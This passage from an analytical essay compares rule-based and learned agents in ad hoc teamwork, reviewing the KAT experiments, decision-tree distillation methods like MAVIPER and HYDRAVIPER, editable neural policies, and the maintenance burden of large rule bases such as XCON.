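Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested an earlier version of KAT in a simulated football game played on half the pitch. The attackers must score within 500 steps, before the ball goes out or the defenders win it. KAT controlled one attacker, and the others came from five teams that had played in a 2013 robot football competition.

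KAT's written knowledge included rules such as this one:

```
impossible shoot(R) if far_from_goal(R)
```

The researchers used 300 games for each type of player to build the trees that predict the other players, and the predictions were right between 66% and 86% of the time. The table shows how often the attackers scored.

| Agent | Two attackers, two defenders | Four attackers, five defenders |
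|---|---|---|
| KAT | 79% | 30% |
| KAT's logic without the predictions | 67% | 26% |
| PLASTIC (learned, 2017) | 80% | 20% |
| PPAS (learned, 2021) | 80% | 20% |

PLASTIC learns several policies and picks the one that best suits its current teammates. PPAS combines the recommendations of its learned policies in a weighted vote.

In the smaller game, KAT did about as well as the learned methods, and in the larger one its team scored 50% more often than theirs. But Dodampegama and Sridharan took the learned methods' scores from the papers on those methods instead of running all the agents side by side. The experiments used the same types of players, but other differences between them could have affected the scores.

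Even without predictions, KAT's logic beat both learned methods in the larger game. The predictions account for only 4 points of KAT's 10-point lead, and the other 6 may come from its written knowledge or from differences between the experiments. In the smaller game, the logic alone was 13 points behind the learned methods, and adding the predictions nearly closed the gap.

KAT also needed much less data. The researchers describe its training set as orders of magnitude smaller than the few hundred thousand examples used to train the learned methods. Elsewhere they give 10,000 examples as typical for KAT, which is a thirtieth of 300,000.

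KAT may have slightly reduced performance when players could see only what was in front of them. Teams with KAT scored in 71% of the smaller games and 18% of the larger ones, compared with 76% and 20% for the original teams without it. Dodampegama and Sridharan attribute these differences mainly to noise. But if each percentage comes from 1,000 games, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points in the smaller games only about 1% of the time.

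### Learned teamwork since then

The learned methods in the football comparison are now old. *JaxAHT* (2026) describes a software library that runs ad hoc teamwork experiments about 95 times faster than earlier software, so training that took a day would take about 15 minutes. This weakens the argument that written rules save data, at least where a good simulator can supply practice quickly. The faster software is less helpful for an assistant that has to learn one family's habits in a real kitchen.

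The same researchers compared learned methods using equal amounts of computing. No method was consistently best, and modeling teammates helped mainly in tasks with distinct roles. They also found that training an agent from scratch with a particular partner underestimates the best possible score with that partner, so a method judged against that estimate may look closer to perfect than it is. The tests used Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game, so they don't show whether newer learned methods would beat KAT at football.

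Learned agents still struggle to work out how to cooperate during play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that this remains hard even for strong methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Davidson and colleagues designed their maze experiment partly to test whether language models had learned this skill without specific training, and most of the models did worse in pairs than alone.

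### What KAT loses without its learned parts

The household experiments measured how much KAT depends on its learned parts. Dodampegama and Sridharan ran 100 daily routines with KAT and a simulated human, who together averaged 26.8 steps and 361 seconds per routine. They then repeated the routines with parts of KAT removed, and with GPT-4o mini choosing every action. The table shows each version's results as a multiple of KAT's.

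| Version | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full KAT | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No prediction of teammates' actions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No anticipation of the next task | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini chooses every action | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Reasoning with rules alone took about 40% more steps than combining rules with learned forecasts. Anticipating the next task made more difference than predicting teammates' actions. In one routine, the forecast let the assistant pick up wine for the guests on its way to the bedroom for a board game, instead of making two trips.

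These forecasts come from KAT's language model, which people can't inspect. The simple statistical forecast was almost as accurate as the unchecked model, so it might be a readable substitute. But the researchers didn't test how many steps KAT would need with it.

Checking the forecasts with KAT's validator also improved performance. In a separate test on 20 routines, removing both the validator and the carefully designed prompts raised the number of steps by 21%. Removing only the prompts raised it by 5%, so keeping the validator prevented most of the increase.

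The reported times leave out planning, which could hide a slowdown from explicit reasoning. KAT took an average of 0.44 seconds to plan for each goal. Even if it had made a new plan at every step, planning would have added only about 12 seconds to a routine of 361 seconds, or 3%. The times also leave out any wait for the language model, which would probably matter more for an agent that consults a language model before every action.

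### More assistants

The team, which included a simulated human, needed about 20% fewer steps with two assistants and 30% fewer with three than it did with one. Planning still took less than half a second per goal, partly because each assistant planned separately.

Larger teams did use more effort in total. Multiplying the number of team members by the relative number of steps gives

```
human + 1 assistant:    2 × 1.0 = 2.0
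human + 2 assistants:   3 × 0.8 = 2.4
human + 3 assistants:   4 × 0.7 = 2.8
```

The largest team therefore used about 40% more effort than the smallest. Some of the extra effort is unavoidable, since toast has to be made before anyone can put it on the table. The researchers didn't run a team of learned agents on the same routines, so the results don't show whether such a team would have shared the work better.

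### A language model in charge

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its result is weak evidence of what a language model could do today. The researchers gave it a lot of help, though, including the rules for each action, the state of the home and a worked example, and they corrected its mistakes up to three times in each trial.

Comparing GPT-4o mini with the full version of KAT also exaggerates the advantage of explicit planning, because GPT-4o mini received neither the task forecasts nor the predictions of the human's actions. KAT without either is a closer match. It took 1.4 times as many steps as full KAT, and GPT-4o mini took 1.5 times as many. GPT-4o mini therefore took about 7% more steps than this version of KAT, though rounding means the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 15%.

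Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, had already reported the same figures and called the language model a "purely data-driven" baseline, but they hadn't trained it for this home. A policy trained on thousands of simulated breakfasts would be a more informative comparison, and neither paper includes one.

### A language model that writes the rules

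A language model can also write a readable policy before play begins. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for Overcooked:

1. A language model writes a decision tree that predicts what the partner will do, and another that uses the prediction to choose an action.
2. The model turns both trees into ordinary code, and the code plays the game with a partner.
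3. The model reads a record of the game, identifies a branch that caused trouble, and suggests a change.
4. It writes a new version, which replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well.

For example, if a soup is ready and the tree predicts that the partner will deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next pot.

Zhang and colleagues compared the trees with six learned policies and two systems that consult a language model during play. The comparison covered five kitchens with two playing positions in each. The trees had the best average score in eight of these ten settings, with a lead of 4% to 9% over the best competitor. The researchers also report a 35.4% improvement over the average of the other methods, but that average includes some weak ones.

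The trees did worse in a kitchen where the players stand on opposite sides of a counter and have to pass things across it. In one position they scored 35.6, while the best learned policy scored 61.3. But they had 97% less delay per decision than the systems that consult a language model during play.

This result suggests that the decision trees in the Overcooked study by Paleja and colleagues usually lost to a neural network at least partly because the trees were small and hard to train. However, the new trees had help that the learned policies may not have had. The language model had already learned from human writing, and a programmer supplied a list of actions and software that turns an action such as "pick up an onion" into movements. Zhang and colleagues also tested the trees with people, but they report comparisons only with two simplified versions of the same method.

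Readable policies can even help software agents coordinate. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model reads one agent's policy code and writes another agent's policy in response. This worked in several simple coordination games and a food-gathering task. The method needs the other agent's code, so it wouldn't help an assistant with a human partner.

### Copying a neural team into trees

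Another approach is to train neural networks first, then build decision trees that imitate them. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended an existing method from single agents to teams. For one agent, the method works like this:

1. The current tree controls the agent in a simulation, which records the situations it gets into.
2. The neural network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation.
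3. The method picks training examples from these, favoring situations where a bad action would be costly.
4. It builds a new tree from the examples. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The tree has to control the agent because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would rarely get into, and the agent has to be able to recover from them.

To decide which situations matter most, the method uses the network's estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s:

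weight(s) = Q(s, network's action) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The weight is small when two kitchen robots are far apart, because most movements are harmless, and large when they are about to collide, because the wrong movement is harmful.

Decision trees trained separately can fail as a team. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets against an opponent that doesn't know which target is real. Separately trained trees both relied mostly on the position of the real target, so the defenders were likely to leave the other one uncovered and reveal which was real. MAVIPER instead grows the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other trees will do once they are finished. Its defenders mostly focused on different targets. Against a range of opponents, they succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 33% for separately trained trees.

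### How close the copies come

When Milani and colleagues replaced one neural agent with a tree of up to six levels, performance stayed at 75% or more of the original in most settings and above 90% in some. This is an easier test than replacing the whole team, because the remaining networks may make up for the tree's weaknesses.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for whole teams of trees with at most four levels. It also introduces a faster method, HYDRAVIPER, which trains each tree separately but picks examples according to what matters to the team.

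| Task | Neural networks | Trees trained separately | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three targets (penalty, lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Defending two targets (reward, higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Three traffic signals in Cologne (queue, lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic signals in Ingolstadt (queue, lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

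HYDRAVIPER's trees had an 18% higher penalty than the networks when three agents had to spread out over three targets without colliding. On the defending task and the Cologne traffic task, the differences were within the margin of error. On the Ingolstadt traffic task, the trees were clearly better than the networks they were trained to imitate. This is possible because the method tests many sets of trees and keeps the one that performs best, not the one that imitates the networks most closely. The networks for the traffic tasks may also have had room for improvement after only 500 training runs.

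HYDRAVIPER took about three and a half minutes to build the trees for the three-target task, while MAVIPER took almost six hours. But the trees copy networks that must be trained first, and that training took 60,000 practice runs for this task. Copying a network can therefore produce a readable policy, but it doesn't reduce the amount of training data needed the way written rules can.

Larger trees didn't always perform better. Trees with four levels did better than those with two or three, but also slightly better than those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that there wasn't enough data to coordinate the larger trees. When data is the limit, a smaller tree can be both easier to read and better at the task.

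The researchers measured performance and running time, but didn't test whether people could understand the trees. A tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves, which a person can read. Seven such trees have up to 112 leaves, which can combine in up to 16^7 (about 268 million) ways. Many of these combinations may never occur, but an overseer would have to work out which ones do. Chen and colleagues believe seven agents was the largest coordinated team for which anyone had trained readable policies. Neural controllers have run 2,510 traffic signals in a simulation.

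### What a fair comparison would equalize

To measure how much performance agents lose by reasoning explicitly, researchers would have to compare them with learned agents under the same conditions. Experiments so far have matched some of these conditions, but not all of them at once.

Researchers should train both kinds of agent on the same games and repeat the test with different amounts of data. KAT might do better than the other agent after 300 football games but worse after 300,000. A household that can provide only a few weeks of breakfasts as training data needs to know which agent does better with that little.

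The comparison should count the computing used before and during the task. A neural policy may take a long time to train but choose each action almost instantly, whereas KAT learns its trees quickly but its solver has to make new plans during the task. *JaxAHT* gave learned methods equal computing in its tests, and Chen and colleagues gave the tree-building methods equal practice in their main comparison.

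**Prior knowledge.** Designers can give a learned agent many of KAT's written rules. In the football game, a filter could remove "shoot" from a neural network's options whenever the player is far from the goal. If KAT still won, that rule couldn't explain its advantage. Researchers should also record how long the rules took to write. Dodampegama and Sridharan argue that writing rules takes much less effort than training a data-driven system, but they don't report the hours.

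KAT and the two learned methods were within one percentage point of each other in the smaller football game but 10 points apart in the larger one, so a test that used only one of these games would give a misleading answer. KAT's rule-based simulated human may also be easier for it to work with than a real person would be. Someone other than the designers should choose the tasks and partners, so that nobody can write rules specifically for the test.

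## What it takes to adapt explicit rules and learned models

Rules that suit one household can be wrong for another, or go out of date when something in the home changes. If a guest with unfamiliar habits comes to stay, the assistant needs to predict a new teammate. If the family buys its first microwave, the assistant needs new facts and rules to use it. If somebody decides to keep the eggs in the pantry and tells the assistant to look there, it has to stop looking in the old place, and an overseer needs to know that it has stopped.

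### Recognizing a new teammate

KAT predicts its teammates' actions with learned decision trees, so a new teammate mainly tests those trees rather than the written rules. Dodampegama and Sridharan studied this in Fort Attack, a simulated game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. Each player can move, turn or shoot, and KAT controls one of the guards.

KAT's trees came from 10,000 observations of two strategies that the researchers had written by hand. In one, the guards stay near the fort and shoot attackers as they approach. In the other, both sides spread out and shoot. During a game, KAT keeps a score for each of its models of each player, starting at 100. When a model predicts the wrong action, it loses points:

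```
penalty = |actual position − predicted position|
        + |actual direction − predicted direction| / 10
```

A model loses one point for a one-unit error in position and a tenth of a point for a one-unit error in direction. KAT uses the model that best matches what the player has been doing, so it can switch models during a game. The table shows how often the guards won.

| How KAT chose its models | Hand-written players | Unfamiliar neural players |
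|---|---|---|
| No switching | 63% | 47% |
| Switching, same penalty for every mistake | 68% | 45% |
| Switching, larger penalty for larger mistakes | 73% | 55% |

The neural players used four strategies that KAT had never observed, so it could only pick the least wrong model. Penalizing every mistake equally didn't help in this case, perhaps because all the models made many mistakes and differed only in the size of those mistakes.

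Each result comes from 150 games. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 points about 6% of the time and at least 8 points about 17% of the time, so the gains are plausible but not certain. Some of the improvement may also have come from revising the trees during play, which the version without switching couldn't do.

Sometimes no existing model fits a player's behavior. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2022) suggests tracking the share of a player's actions that each model predicts correctly. The agent keeps a model while that share stays above a threshold, and considers learning a new one if every model falls below it. The Fort Attack results don't separate the effect of learning a new model from that of choosing among existing ones.

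The 2022 paper also compares KAT with GPL, a neural method for teams whose members change. GPL trained for 9.6 million steps. The share of shots that hit an attacker was higher for KAT's guard than for GPL's in games with three of the four neural strategies, and about the same with the fourth. But KAT had information that it could shoot only targets within range, which would raise this share without any adaptation to teammates.

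An overseer can read KAT's scores to see which model it is using for each teammate. Learned agents can choose between models too. PLASTIC did much the same with its learned policies in the football comparison.

Written rules can also contain assumptions about teammates. In another version of Fort Attack, attackers can hide in a forest that only KAT's guard can see into. KAT can tell another guard about a hidden attacker, and one of its rules is that the guard will then shoot. With the hand-written players, sending these messages raised the win rate from 58% to 73% for one strategy and from 8% to 19% for the other. With the neural players, the effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3. Dodampegama and Sridharan explain that guards using the strategy that lost 6 points shoot continuously anyway, so the messages hardly matter. KAT uses its scores only to choose among its decision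 trees, so the rule would stay the same even if teammates never acted on the messages.

### From a remark to a rule

Some surprises don't require a new rule. KAT can assume that any default is false when an observation would otherwise contradict it. A guard that expects attackers to spread out can therefore still reason about a frontal attack. But this fallback can't supply knowledge that the program lacks, such as how a microwave door works.

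KAT can learn that from a remark. Suppose the human mentions that an assistant can't put the cake in the microwave because the door is closed. Dodampegama and Sridharan describe how KAT turns this into a rule:

1. GPT-4o mini receives the remark, two worked examples and the forms a rule can take, and writes a candidate rule. KAT discards any output in the wrong format.
2. KAT checks whether its program already contains the objects in the rule. If cake is new, the language model assigns it to an existing category, such as food.
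3. KAT looks up synonyms for the verb, so that it doesn't add "pick" as a new action when it already has "grab".
4. It replaces the particular agent, cake and microwave with variables, and adds the rule if the program doesn't already contain it.

The result might look like this:

```
impossible put_in(A, O, E) if ¬opened(E)
```

A remark about one cake becomes a rule about a category of objects. KAT gives a new action the narrowest categories that fit, and widens them if a later remark requires it. If widening extended this rule to every appliance, the assistant could no longer put bread in a toaster, because a toaster has no door to open. The procedure also doesn't check whether the remark was true.

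### Rules from failed actions

KAT can also learn by trying actions in simulation. If an action doesn't have the expected effect, KAT may be missing a condition that forbids it. If the action has an extra effect, KAT is missing a causal law. It then simulates the action from many starting situations and builds a decision tree that separates the attempts with unexpected results from the rest.

The branches of the tree supply candidate rules, and KAT keeps those with support from at least 90% of the relevant examples. For instance, it learned that an agent can't switch on an appliance while its door is open:

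```
¬occurs(switch_on(R, E), I) ← holds(opened(E), I)
```

An earlier version of KAT, which learned only from simulated actions, shows how requiring so much support can lead it to miss rules. Dodampegama and Sridharan removed three rules from its Fort Attack program and four from its football program, then ran the learning procedure 20 times for each game. Little of what KAT learned was wrong (precision was 1.00 in Fort Attack and 0.89 in football), but it missed more than half of what it needed (recall was 0.43 and 0.47). Recall improved with more experience.

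The rules it did learn were still useful. On average, the guards' win rate rose from 47% to 52% across the four neural strategies, and the football team's scoring rate rose from 24% to 29% across five sets of teammates. In each game, one strategy or set of teammates showed no improvement.

### An assistant with missing knowledge

The household experiments combined both ways of learning. Dodampegama and Sridharan added an assistant with incomplete knowledge to a team of a simulated human and a fully informed assistant. They put the missing share of knowledge at around 40–45%, although it varied by type. During the tasks, the human described what the informed assistant could and couldn't do. The table shows how much the new assistant learned on average over ten episodes of three runs each.

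| Knowledge | At the start | Missing | Learned after one run | Learned after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 17 of 31 | 14 | 4–5 | 8–9 |
| Actions | 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Causal laws | 6 of 9 | 3 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Executability conditions | 16 of 26 | 10 | 6–7 | 9–10 |

The learned rules had a precision of 0.96 for causal laws and 1.0 for executability conditions. The reported recall was 1.0 for both, which is puzzling because the assistant was still missing several rules after the first run. The recall figure may cover only the rules the assistant had a chance to learn. Even after three runs, the assistant didn't know about five or six of the missing objects.

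In a separate test of 20 trials, the team with the learned knowledge needed 24% fewer steps and 16% less time than the team without it. Without that knowledge, an assistant often couldn't find a valid plan, so it contributed nothing. The 24% reduction is roughly what one would expect when an idle assistant starts to help, since adding a second informed assistant had saved about 20% of the steps.

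A program generated all the remarks from a template, which stated that an agent could or couldn't do something to an object and gave the reason. It took the reasons from the simulated home and from programs that already contained the true rules, so the language model had to turn a sentence made from a rule back into a rule. This is a fair test of translation, but real people leave things out and make mistakes. Someone might shout "Not in there!" as the assistant reaches for the microwave, without mentioning the door, and the assistant would have to work out the reason.

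### Three ways to move the eggs

Unlike a remark about microwaves, an order to look for the eggs in the pantry conflicts with the assistant's existing habit of looking in the fridge. Someone can change a symbolic agent's default location for eggs from the fridge to the pantry. Its next plan will start at the pantry unless another rule or an observation indicates that the eggs are elsewhere.

With a neural policy, developers would usually change the simulation so that the eggs are in the pantry, then retrain the policy. They would then need to test it, because retraining could also change how it makes toast. A rule-based filter could stop the policy from going to the fridge for eggs, but wouldn't teach it to go to the pantry.

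A language-model agent is the easiest to correct because anyone can add a sentence to its instructions. But the agent might not follow that sentence every time, as when GPT-4o mini headed for the distant desk, and an overseer can't tell from the instruction alone what the agent will do.

### A network that people can edit

Some learned policies can be edited like rules. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) describes a neural network that learns a policy by reinforcement learning. The finished policy can often be translated into an answer set program, which a person can edit and translate back into the network without further training.

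This works because each node in the network acts like a logical "and" or "or". An input of 1 means true and −1 means false. An "and" node multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and then adds a bias β:

```
true if   Σ w·x + β > 0,   where β = max|w| − Σ|w|
```

With two inputs and weights of 6, the bias is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the node is true. If only one is true, the total is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, so the node is false. Changing the bias to +6 turns it into an "or" node, which needs only one true input.

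During training, the weights can take any value. Afterwards, a program removes connections that make little or no difference and sets the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. A weight of −6 means "not". Each node then corresponds exactly to one or more written rules.

Baugh and colleagues tested this in a small corridor where an agent had to open three doors and walk to a goal. They then changed the task so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and use its door-opening action on it. An ordinary network trained on the original task couldn't finish the new one without more training. But when they edited the rules of their own agent, it finished in the fewest possible steps, both before and after they translated the rules back into a network. They also succeeded with a version where the agent had to stand on the goal and use the same action.

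The edited program included this rule:

```
action(toggle) ← a_1, not a_3, a_12
```

The names a_1, a_3 and a_12 stand for things in the agent's view that a separate part of the network learned to detect. People can edit the rule safely only if they know what each name means, and the two-way translation doesn't cover the part of the network that defines them. The researchers made the edits themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a household could do the same. Retraining an ordinary network for such a small task might also be quick.

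Of 32 agents trained in the corridor, 6 didn't learn to finish it, and one of the other 26 couldn't be turned into usable rules. Translation sets the remaining weights to the same size, which can change a decision that depended on one input counting more than another. In the agent that couldn't be translated, this made two actions true at once.

Translation also reduced performance somewhat in other tasks. In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi game with 300 starting positions, the processed networks failed to finish from an average of about three. None of the tasks involved a teammate.

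### One exception, a different breakfast

Being able to edit a rule doesn't guarantee that the edit will do only what the person intended. Suppose an assistant plans breakfast with these rules:

```
at(eggs, fridge)     ← not moved(eggs)
at(eggs, pantry)     ← moved(eggs)
fresh(eggs)          ← at(eggs, fridge)
breakfast(omelette)  ← fresh(eggs)
breakfast(cereal)    ← not breakfast(omelette)
```

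At first, nothing establishes that the eggs have moved, so the assistant concludes that they are in the fridge, that they are fresh, and that breakfast is an omelette. Then somebody moves the eggs to the pantry and adds one fact:

```
moved(eggs)
```

The assistant now correctly derives that the eggs are in the pantry. But it can no longer derive that they are fresh, so it withdraws the omelette and serves cereal. The solver reports no error because the program is still consistent. Whoever wrote the freshness rule used the fridge as a sign that eggs were fresh, and the person who moved the eggs may never have read that rule.

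Software can help find such effects by running the old and new programs on the same situations and listing every conclusion that differs. KAT plans quickly enough that comparing two versions in a thousand test kitchens would take around 15 minutes. A person would have to decide which differences were intended, and the comparison would miss any effect that didn't appear in the test kitchens.

Developers can compare a neural policy's actions before and after retraining in the same way. With the symbolic agent, they can also trace a change through the rules. In this example, they can trace the cereal back through the missing omelette to the freshness rule, so they know what to fix.

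Correcting one agent in a team can make its teammates' predictions about it wrong. If a second assistant has learned that the first always goes to the fridge for eggs, it may keep planning around that trip after a correction has stopped it. The second assistant then has to adapt to the first much as it would to a new teammate. This can happen whether the correction is an edited rule, new training or an extra instruction.

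### Keeping 6,200 rules up to date

These interactions become harder to manage as the number of rules grows. The best-known example is XCON, also called R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to choose the components for its customers' computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

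Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year means changing 3,100 rules, or about 60 a week. A set that size also contains more than 19 million pairs of rules. Most pairs are probably unrelated, but an engineer who changes a rule has to find the other rules that are related to it. In response, DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year. But Wright notes that rules had advantages over the conventional programming DEC tried before.

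XCON's history shows that rules can take a lot of work to maintain when the world changes quickly, but not that a learned model would have taken less. A model trained on past orders would also have had to keep up with DEC's changing products, and it would have had no examples of a computer that hadn't gone on sale yet. With rules, engineers could at least describe the new computer before anyone ordered it.

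Other rule-based systems shared XCON's difficulty. *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases* (Zacharias, 2008) starts from the observation that people think of rules as simple to create, but find them hard to debug and hard to write without faults. Similarly, each of the breakfast program's five rules is easy to write and read, but changing the eggs' location still changes the menu.

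### How much language models can help

Language models can now do much of the rule writing. GPT-4o mini occasionally produced rules in the wrong format for KAT, but most of its output was correct. Current models could probably also search a large program for rules that a change might affect.

KAT's tests are weak evidence about a system as large as XCON, though. The complete household program had 35 causal laws and executability conditions, and the assistant had to learn at most 13 of them. XCON's engineers changed more than 13 rules every two days on average. A language model could draft 60 rules in minutes, and a person could read them in five hours at five minutes each. Checking how those 60 rules interact with the other 6,140 would be much more work.

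Automatic tests can do part of that checking, as the score check did for the Overcooked trees that a language model rewrote. Such a test catches edits that lower the score, but it would miss an edit that makes a team serve cereal instead of omelettes if the team serves both equally quickly. To catch that change, someone would have to include the choice of breakfast in the test, or notice the cereal and report it.

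Making rules easier to write could also make the maintenance problem worse. If adding an exception takes only a sentence, people may keep adding exceptions instead of repairing the rule that causes the trouble. In the breakfast program, someone could quickly bring back the omelette by adding a rule that eggs in the pantry are fresh too, but the assistant would then treat any egg in the pantry as fresh, however long it had been there.
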